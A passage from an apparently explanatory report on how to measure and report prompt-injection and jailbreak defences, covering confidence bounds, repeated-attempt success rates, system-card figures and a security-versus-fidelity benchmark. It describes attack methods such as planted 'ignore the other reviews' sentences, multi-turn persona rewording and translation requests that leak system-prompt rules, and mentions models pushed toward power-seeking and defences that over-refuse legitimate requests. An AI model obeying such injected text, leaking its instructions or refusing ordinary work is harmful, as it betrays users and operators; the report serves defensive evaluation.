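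But attackers that made fewer queries also did considerable damage. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 28% of cases after six revisions, and Jain and colleagues gave their attackers fifteen rounds. An attacker can also practise unnoticed on their own account with the same product. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences against the same model, 67% worked again. A payment agent's developer should therefore assume a patient attacker even if the product blocks accounts that send thousands of queries.

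Static tests are still useful because many attackers, like many Tensor Trust players, copy what has worked before. PIGuard would have stopped anyone who pasted AgentDojo's standard attack into a document. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Static tests are also easy to run and repeatable, and failing one proves that a defence is vulnerable.

A pass is much less informative. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero ASRs on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a coding agent's safeguard had an ASR of 0.00% in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but that a researcher later broke it in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

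Cost and comparability are harder problems. Jain and colleagues ran five contests for most combinations of scenario and models, He and colleagues could afford only 40 cases, and Ma and colleagues ran their tests once and reported no confidence intervals. Rando and colleagues point out that results in image recognition research were comparable because everyone limited the attacker to tiny changes in the pixels. Text has no equivalent limit. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

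Reusing successful attacks would take less work, but it turns the adaptive test back into a static one. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attack sequences on a different model, only 12% worked. A developer who tested a new model with attacks saved from an old one would see a low attack success rate even if the new model were just as easy to break.

The other way to make results comparable is to run the same attacking program with the same budget against every defence, as AutoDojo does. Developers can then tune their defences against that program, so Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target. Ma and colleagues reply that AutoDojo would run again and search for attacks that still get past the retrained defence.

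That reply is only partly convincing, since a program can find only the attacks it can write. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red is weak evidence of how it would do against other attackers. He et al. saw the problem on a small scale when they trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from one program, RL-Hammer, along with some fixed ones. The average success rate of five unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33% to 20%, but one of the five became more successful, and a different adaptive attacker still hijacked 40% of its tasks.

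Using several attackers makes this kind of tuning harder. In the ICML benchmark, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they also ran three times as many contests. Human testers can add attacks that automated attackers miss or refuse to write. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving these testers full details of the defence. They also advise researchers who build a defence to try to break it themselves and to publish the code so that others can try.

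## What a low or zero failure rate leaves open

A defence can withstand every attack by human and automated testers and still fail in use. Its residual risk is the likelihood and harm of attacks that still succeed despite the defence. Some of this risk comes from failures the developer knows about but has not fixed, perhaps because a fix would block too many legitimate requests. Some comes from failures that testers could have found but missed because they tried only a sample of attacks or ran each one only a few times. The rest comes from kinds of attack that nobody tested.

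Developers can measure a known failure by rerunning it, and can calculate an upper limit on the failures that sampling missed. They can't calculate one for kinds of attack they haven't tested, so a security score of 100% may leave most of the risk unmeasured.

### The rule of three

Suppose n independent attacks all fail. If each one had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

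(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would be a more than 95% chance of at least one attack succeeding. In Kaur's example, a model that resists all 520 requests in AdvBench could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

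A zero is much weaker evidence in a small test. In Jain and colleagues' adaptive benchmark, three attacking models each had five contests to make an advertising assistant insert a malicious link. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 15 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 18% on its failure rate (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 20%). In another scenario, the attackers got Opus 4.6 to approve vulnerable code in 3 of 15 contests. This difference is only weak evidence that the model is safer in the first scenario, because if it were equally vulnerable in both, all three failures would fall in the same scenario about 22% of the time.

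### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

According to an Anthropic announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts in a commissioned test of a coding agent's safeguard succeeded. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.42%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is 3/72, or about 4.2%.

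The 0.42% is the right upper bound on the average success rate of those 72 scenarios if somebody runs them all again, provided that the runs are independent. This holds even if some scenarios are easier to break than others.

Developers usually want to know about new scenarios from the same source, and repeated runs help less with that. The right bound for new scenarios is between 0.42% and 4.2%, because the effective sample size can be anything from 720 down to 72 (if all ten runs of a scenario always give the same result). The test results can't narrow this range, because testers estimate the correlation within scenarios from how successful attacks cluster, and there were none. A cautious reader should use 4.2%, or a higher figure if the scenarios are variations on a few ideas.

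Ten runs can also miss a real weakness. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. At the same 95% level, the clean result is compatible with about a tenth of the scenarios having a weakness this size.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, with the company's strongest safeguards, resisted all ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The upper bounds on its failure rate are 0.23% counting attempts and 2.3% counting scenarios. With the same safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,290 attempts, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer Opus 5 when both have them. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 3.7% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 31.5%.

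### How far a clean result should change our minds

An upper bound excludes high failure rates but doesn't show how strongly a clean result, one with no failures, favours one lower rate over another. Kaur measures this by comparing a worrying rate with one half as high. A clean run on 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test without a failure 59% of the time.

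A single failure in 520 prompts proves that the system has a weakness, but it can also be evidence for a lower failure rate over a higher one. We would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at 0.5%.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur considers someone who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely and that releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily. To justify release, a test with no failures must be a hundred times as likely at the lower rate as at the worrying rate. This takes 915 independent trials if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

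### Fifteen attempts instead of one

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, reports results for one attempt and for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. The benchmark builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 28 new scenarios in which hidden text is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or moving money. The table compares three models' reported results with the formula.

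| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5. Even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

This is probably because attacks differ in strength. Suppose one attack in thirty has a 6% chance of working on Opus 5 each time it is tried, and the others never work. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.2%. If an attacker picks an attack at random and tries it 15 times, a useless attack will fail every time, while a stronger one has a 60% chance of working at least once. The overall chance of success is one-thirtieth of 60%, or 2.0%, which matches the reported figure. The formula overestimates the risk because it gives every attempt a 0.2%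 chance, when most of the later attempts repeat an attack that can't succeed. It also overestimates the risk if the attacker tries different attacks on one scenario and some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

The formula's error grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported rate, but 99% for 100.

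Anthropic's other tests show how unevenly successes can be spread across scenarios. An attacking program made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5, which reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks and 0.54% on tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface. The coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, but the interface successes all came from one of 14. In that scenario, the attack worked about 7.5% of the time, so an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. The 0.54% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an application that resembles that scenario.

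A safeguard can also lower the share of successful attempts without reducing the number of scenarios an attacker can break. When Anthropic added a check on incoming text to Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful coding attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be due to chance.

The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 attacks selected because they worked well across models. They are probably stronger than most attacks, so the rates don't estimate what happens to an average user. Anthropic also tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

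### From rates to losses

To decide whether a failure rate is acceptable, a developer needs to know how many attacks to expect and what each success would cost:

expected loss = hostile attempts × success rate × average loss per success

Even a 0.1% success rate means about ten successes in 10,000 hostile attempts. Zero successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with about 42 successes in 10,000 similar attempts, or about 420 by the more cautious bound.

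Two system prompts with the same ASR can have very different expected losses. Suppose a shop tests two prompts for its support bot, and each lets through ten of 10,000 attacks. With the first prompt, all ten attackers learn the bot's greeting rules, which costs the shop perhaps $10 each, or $100 in total. With the second, nine attackers learn the greeting rules and the tenth gets a false refund of $5,000, for a total of $5,090. Once attackers know about the refund, they will probably try for refunds instead of greeting rules, and the loss could become far larger with no change to the prompt.

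Models resist some harmful actions better than others. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent in 20 scenarios, and attacks never worked in the five that required it to delete files or database records, or to secretly copy an outsider on emails. Attacks that sent data to an attacker or changed access permissions worked more often. The same ASR would therefore be a greater concern for a company with confidential files than for one whose main fear is deletion.

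The count of hostile attempts must also match how the tester measured the success rate. In the same study, the injection succeeded in 12 of the 20 scenarios when the agent met it at the first step, but in none when it came at the fourth or fifth, largely because the agent had often finished before reading that far. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the attack. A developer should therefore multiply a rate like Anthropic's by the number of attacks the agent reads, since many attacks planted on web pages may never reach it.

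Multiplying the harm from one success by the number of successes works for refunds, which cost money each time, but not for a single password, because further leaks may add little harm after the first. The relevant measure for a password is the chance of at least one success, which is over 99.99% for 10,000 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance of success each. Reducing the success rate to 0.01% would still leave a 63% chance of a leak, so taking the password out of the prompt is much more effective.

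### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Running every attack thousands of times costs too much for most developers, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller tests. The simplest is to repeat each attack until the results stop changing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran requests on Llama 3.1 8B up to 20 times each. A single run agreed with the majority result for 92.5% of requests, and three runs raised this to 95%. But the majority result is a poor standard for security, because a request that gets a harmful answer in 9 runs out of 20 counts as safe.

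*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of each prompt's failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 runs. That many runs may be enough for common failures, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 runs. In that case, its estimate would settle at zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests an attacker will break after many tries. They start from the same observation as the Gray Swan comparison, that success rates differ between requests. They assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to a small test. If n is the number of tries in the test and N a larger number, their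 main formula is:

ASR after N tries = 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The fitted number α controls how quickly the share of unbroken requests shrinks. For example, if 40% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the unbroken share halves from 60% to 30% by 1,000 tries, so the ASR is 70%.

Feng and colleagues tested a way to predict the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per request. Across 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that an attack with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. The ranking of the attack methods also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly changing the letters of a request did worse than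 a trained attacker on one try but better by the fifteenth.

These predictions are impressive for systems that break easily. In all twelve combinations, the true ASR after 1,000 tries was at least 72%, so the results don't show how well the method works for a defence that almost never fails. The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is tried enough times. If some requests can never succeed, the formula will overstate the risk at large numbers of tries. A judge that mistakes failed attacks for successful ones would cause the same error.

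The reported rates for Opus 5 show how much the assumption matters. The table extends them in three ways: with equal chances for every attempt, with the one-in-thirty mixture described above, and with a beta distribution fitted to the two reported figures.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same chance | 0.2% | 3.0% | 18% | 86% |
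| One attack in thirty works 6% of the time | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Success rates follow a beta distribution | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 10.5% |

The last two rows match the published results equally well but differ threefold at 1,000 attempts. Only more testing can show which is closer to the truth.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a different increase in scale, where a model receives many more distinct queries than the testers tried. For each test query, they measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the model normally refuses. They then look at the highest probabilities, since a few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk.

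The method assumes that if p is the probability that the most effective of n queries works, −ln(p) shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose the best of 100 attacks works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 5.2, so the best of 10,000 attacks should work about 0.6% of the time. Applying it once more gives about 2% for the best of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

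They tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for these requests, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also generated 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards choices such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the test used only multiple-choice questions with two answers.

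A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a developer calculating losses, but the forecast is still far more informative than test results showing zero failures. It can also reveal a risk that isn't obvious from any single query. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. With only ten values, chance can move the trend considerably, and a small test may contain none of the most dangerous queries. Feng and colleagues likewise say that their fitted curve applies to one combination of requests, attacker, model and judge, and may change if any of them changes. Both methods therefore estimate failures that sampling missed, but not failures from kinds of attack that the test left out.

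### Can untested kinds of attack have a probability?

Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester assumes some link between the two. A system could fail on every attack of one kind, and that kind could be almost absent from the test but make up nearly all later attacks. Suppose 95% of future attacks resemble the tested ones and succeed at most 0.42% of the time, while the other 5% are of a new kind that always works. The overall success rate could then reach 5.4%, nearly all of it from attacks that the test left out. The new kind's share could also grow, because attackers choose which attacks to use.

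Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how a researcher later broke the coding agent's safeguard with an attack from outside the tested set. Both the 0.42% and the 4.2% were still correct, because each is a limit on an average over the tested population.

People can still estimate the probability that an untested attack will succeed, as they do with election results. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, and each failed at least 71% of the time. That is a good reason to expect that a skilled attacker will break a new defence of the same sort. But the estimate depends on judging which past cases are relevant. A vendor could reasonably argue that its product is unlike those twelve, and running the old benchmark again would not settle the argument.

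One response is to bound the failure rate for a stated attacker and claim nothing about others. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise hold that a success rate has meaning only under a particular threat model. Anthropic does part of this by describing the attacker in its adaptive tests, who can optimise attacks on the test scenarios and make many attempts. The company considers this generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk detection when they retry. In the coding test, however, the attacking program had trained on earlier models, so it was weaker in one respect than an attacker that had practised on Opus 5.

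Another team can check a bound of this kind by recreating the attacker and trying to exceed it. But the bound takes a lot of work to obtain. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. To show with 95% confidence that such an expert would succeed less than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 independent campaigns, all of which fail.

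Fewer campaigns may be enough if the attackers are good at telling weak defences from strong ones. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a campaign is nine times as likely to fail if the system is acceptable. If the team would also break an acceptable system 85% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends testing the attackers on a known vulnerable system, because their failure against a new defence means little if they can't break the vulnerable system either.

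The other response is to describe the remaining risk in words. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red teaming to find a system's weaknesses and the attacks that exploit them, which doesn't depend on a failure rate. OpenAI did this in December 2025 when, according to The Decoder, it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Kaur favours calculation where possible but accepts that some harms are too rare for any practical test. For these, Kaur wants developers to state that a clean result can't establish safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

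The warning that prompt injection may never be solved applies equally to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so anyone choosing between them needs numbers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. For untested attacks, a specific description of what wasn't tested is better than an invented percentage. A developer who learns that nobody tested instructions hidden in images can switch off image uploads or limit what the agent may do after reading an image.

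## What to report beside the overall score

Readers can act on gaps in testing, and on weaknesses that an average hides, only if the report mentions them. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the technology company Cisco, shows how much an average can hide. It compared 15 proprietary models from five companies in two tests. In the single-turn test, each model gave one answer to each of 2,006 attack prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could continue after a refusal by rewording the request, adopting a persona or splitting the task into parts. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the first test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the second, and the models ranked in a different order.

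| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning looked equally secure in the single-turn test, but multi-turn attacks succeeded eleven times as often against Grok, which a buyer who saw only the single-turn results would miss. Averaging the two results would hide such differences, because Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro would score about the same (46% and 48%) despite having opposite weaknesses. A report should also include the model's settings, since turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn ASR.

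Extra turns don't fully explain the difference between the columns. An attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after one message, so no model is safer against a multi-turn attacker than against a single-turn one. The Nova models' multi-turn rates are probably lower because the two tests used different attacks. The multi-turn rates are also less precise than they look, because each model's roughly 466 multi-turn attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation probably have similar results.

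Multi-turn success rates also vary with the attacker's goal. Across all 15 models, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time when the goal concerned bomb threats and 61.33% when it concerned murder. The rate for prompt extraction, which matters to anyone with a confidential system prompt, was 41.33%. But that rate comes from 75 attacks, five per model, so each model's rate could only be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang warn against treating rates from such small groups as stable estimates. They also tested the models outside any product, so the 41.33% isn't a leak rate for real applications.

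### Cisco's three proposals

Conley and Chang want developers to publish the ASR for each attack strategy, such as role-play, whenever they release a model. They also propose holding a release for review if the ASR rises by more than three percentage points on any of the three most successful attack techniques or the three weakest content types. They recommend that a person review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points, which applies to eight of the 15 models.

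The first proposal is the most useful because, within each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 points.

The thresholds in the other two need revising. Conley and Chang chose three points because that exceeds the widest margin of error for any model's single-turn ASR (2.11 points). But that margin applies to the full set of 2,006 prompts. If a technique has 100 prompts and an ASR of about 30%, the margin is nine points, so a three-point rise would often be due to chance. The 15-point rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose ASR rose fivefold. A limit on the multi-turn ASR itself would be a better trigger.

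SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Cisco sells security products, so it gains if readers lose confidence in models' own defences. It also chose the attacks, favouring ones that tend to succeed, and judged which ones worked. None of this makes the advice wrong, and OWASP also recommends controls outside the model. But an outside team should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact rates.

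### Six figures for one model

OpenAI now publishes separate scores for direct and indirect prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is its system card for the October versions of those two models. 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives GPT-6 Sol's scores as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, or about one failure in 10,000 attempts and one in 35. The first figure matters for a tutoring bot that reads only what the student types and the second for an assistant that reads email, so an average of the two would be wrong for both.

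Readers also need to know who attacked and how often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) identifies GPT-Red as the attacker in these tests and reports a success rate per attempt, calculated by dividing the number of successes by the number of queries to the model under attack.

OpenAI doesn't report whether the attacks in its injection tests were held out from training, so the 99.99% is harder to interpret than the jailbreak scores. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the fixed prompts and all the multi-turn jailbreaks came from an attacker that had no part in training. It also gives confidence intervals for the fixed prompts and results for different numbers of multi-turn attempts.

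The table collects published injection results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-Red rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Test | How OpenAI or Anthropic counted | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks in connected services | Fixed attacks | 0.0% |
| GPT-Red, direct | Per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Per attempt | 3.77% |
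| Stronger known attacks on search and tool use | Fixed attacks | 9.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% |

A vendor who built a product on this model could quote any of these figures truthfully. In the last two rows, the benchmark company and the number of attempts are the same, but OpenAI used a larger set of attacks than Anthropic did. For the newer models, readers therefore shouldn't directly compare the 8.5% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on the larger set with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 on the smaller one.

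Even the ranking of OpenAI's own models depends on the test. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, the small GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, and Sol did worst. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security gives, Sol did best and Luna did worst.

OpenAI has since dropped the two tests with fixed attacks because recent models score too well on them to be told apart. That is reasonable, but the last scores it published for the search and tool test ranged from 89.7% to 94.6%. One line with the final result would let readers check whether newer models stop those attacks.

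A model's name doesn't identify its version either. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.998 for handling severe biological requests safely in OpenAI's September results and 0.980 in the October results that 鲍 reports. The test may also have changed, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.943 to 0.954. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. A security score for a system prompt therefore needs a date and an exact model version so that readers know what it applied to.

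### Content lost to a defence

OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A defence can also harm responses to legitimate requests without refusing them, by silently leaving out text it should have handled.

*SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates product reviews into Spanish. One review contains a sentence telling the model to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. The model can obey the sentence, translate it like the rest, or leave it out. An ordinary injection test counts the last two outcomes as equally secure, although leaving the sentence out makes the translation incomplete.

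To tell the outcomes apart, Hermon and colleagues wrote test items in which each leads to a different answer. In one, the task is to list the universities in a passage, and the planted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys will answer "California". A model that treats the sentence as part of the passage will add Stanford to the list, and one that drops the sentence will leave Stanford out. In their terms, security is the share of planted sentences that the model didn't obey, and fidelity is the share whose content it kept. These are some of the results on 1,168 items:

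| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Defensive Tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

SecAlign and Defensive Tokens are nearly tied on security alone. Hermon and colleagues looked at the 574 items on which the undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the planted sentence. With SecAlign, the model treated the sentence as ordinary text in 54% of them and dropped it in 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with Defensive Tokens. In 252 further scenarios with agents, security ranged from 94% to 100% while fidelity ranged from 32% to 73%. Letting models reason for longer raised average security across seven models from 70.5% to 83.1% but left fidelity almost unchanged.

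These percentages cover only sentences that look like commands, so the 46.3% doesn't mean that a support bot with Defensive Tokens would miss half of what customers write. But customers do write such sentences. A customer might correct an order by writing "Ignore my last message and use my old address", and a bot told to disregard such sentences may send the parcel to the wrong place. For an agent that makes payments, ignoring a legitimate sentence may be a less serious mistake than obeying a malicious one. Hermon and colleagues accept that the right balance depends on the application, which is a good reason to publish both figures.

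Publishing only the security score also gives developers no reason to fix the loss of fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text over dropping it. On an editing task left out of training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security rose from 98.9% to 99.3%. A team that measured only security would have seen almost no benefit, though this result is for one model.

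Many developers don't report how much their defences hinder legitimate users. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reviews six published defences for applications that connect models to tools. Only three had a usable false positive rate. In one of those three, the full set of protections wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless requests and cut the share of completed tasks from 93.5% to 78.4%.

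The false refusal rate can miss a loss of quality. OpenAI reported that when it trained GPT-5 Mini to put trusted instructions first, the model's over-refusal score on TensorTrust barely changed, but a score for how much people like its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Anyone who publishes a security score should also report at least the false refusal rate and, for tasks such as translation or summarising, the share of content lost.

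### Official guidance and a ten-item checklist

Official bodies ask for adversarial testing but say little about how to report the results. According to Conley and Chang, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI call for such tests. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity tests for high-risk systems from December 2027. Conley and Chang note that these documents don't specify whether the attacker gets one turn or several, whether to separate results by strategy, or how to mark results based on few attacks.

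AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It covers only single-turn conversations, and its developers acknowledge that this limits the hazards it can assess. According to Dziemian (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped design Gray Swan's public injection competition.

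The checklist that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş drew up after auditing their own filter, CASCADE, is much more specific. They ask developers to report:

1. how each outcome, such as allowing a text, blocking it or referring it to a person, counts towards the score, and how often each occurred;
2. the share of texts referred to a person, and the share of blocked texts that really were attacks;
3. where the test records came from, how many derive from other records, and the results for each source;
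4. the score of a simple rule that reads only the wrappers or other traces of how the builders made the corpus;
5. the original behind each derived record, and the results for both;
6. duplicates and overlap with the defence's own examples, with scores recalculated without them;
7. evidence that the versions under comparison share the parts they are supposed to share, and that each part received the right kind of input;
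8. whether earlier inputs affect later decisions, and what happens when the same input comes up again;
9. the result for each record, with the score and threshold behind it;
10. how the developers chose the final settings, and on which data.

Each item addresses a problem found in the audit. For example, only 55% of the texts that the pipeline denied were attacks, which neither the recall nor the false positive rate showed. One component was supposed to check a model's answers, but it received copies of the inputs because the corpus contained no answers. The released code had four values for one threshold, and the test records were inconsistent with the value set in the deployment files.

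Most of the checklist applies to system prompts. The seventh item means testing the old and new prompts on the same model with the same settings, and the tenth means disclosing how many versions the developer tried. But the audit involved no adaptive attacks, so the checklist has no items on how strong the attacker was or how many attempts it had. It also omits known failures and an expiry date for results.

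### A report for an imaginary support bot

Suppose a shop has hardened the system prompt of its support bot, which can look up orders and issue refunds. The table is a complete public report, with invented figures and 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the three results on the attack corpus account for the fact that attacks in the same family tend to have similar results.

| Item | Entry |
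|---|---|
| System | Prompt version 14 on one dated version of a named model, with its settings; tested 1 December 2026 |
| To protect | Refund rules in the prompt, other customers' orders, refunds above $50 |
| Attacker | A customer in the chat window who can't see the prompt but can start new chats |
| Not tested | Image uploads (switched off) and stolen staff accounts |
| Attack corpus | 60 families of ten attacks: 25 families from public datasets, 20 from the bot's logs, 15 from an outside tester |
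| Judge | A person who read every answer |
| Seen in tuning | 30 families, chosen at random; the developer tried 14 versions |
| Tuned attacks | 3 of 300 succeeded: 1.0% (0% to 2.3%) |
| Held-out attacks, run once | 18 of 300 succeeded: 6.0% (0.7% to 13%) |
| Original prompt on the same held-out attacks | 66 of 300 succeeded: 22% (12% to 33%) |
| Worst held-out family | Requests for a translation of the rules: 8 of 10 succeeded (49% to 94%) |
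| Adaptive attack | A named program with 15 attempts per campaign learned a refund rule in 9 of 40 campaigns (12% to 38%). It got an improper refund or another customer's data in none (upper bound 7%). |
| Cost to customers | The bot wrongly refused or mishandled 16 of 500 ordinary messages: 3.2% (2.0% to 5.1%). The original prompt did so for 5. |
| Command-like customer messages | The bot mishandled 9 of 50: 18% (10% to 31%) |
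| Known open failures | Translation requests still reveal refund rules; a ban would shut out customers who write in Spanish |
| Retest | After any change to the prompt, model or tools, after a successful attack, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The shop could advertise a security score of 99% from the tuned attacks, 94% from the held-out attacks, 77.5% from the adaptive test, or 100% if it counted only improper refunds and data leaks. The interval for the held-out attacks is wide because 16 of the 18 successes came from just three families. The result for the worst family is probably somewhat too high because the shop picked that family out of 30 for having the most successes, but it clearly shows where the prompt is weak.

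The individual rows are more useful to the shop than any of those scores. A determined customer can learn the refund rules, so the shop should write them as if they were public. No campaign produced an improper refund, but the upper bound of 7% is too high when money is at stake, so ordinary software should enforce the $50 limit.

Once the shop has done both, it may not want the hardened prompt. Version 14 mishandles 22 more messages per thousand than the original, and much of what it protects would no longer be secret. The developer could miss this trade-off if the report gave only the ASR.

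### Objections from buyers, vendors and small teams

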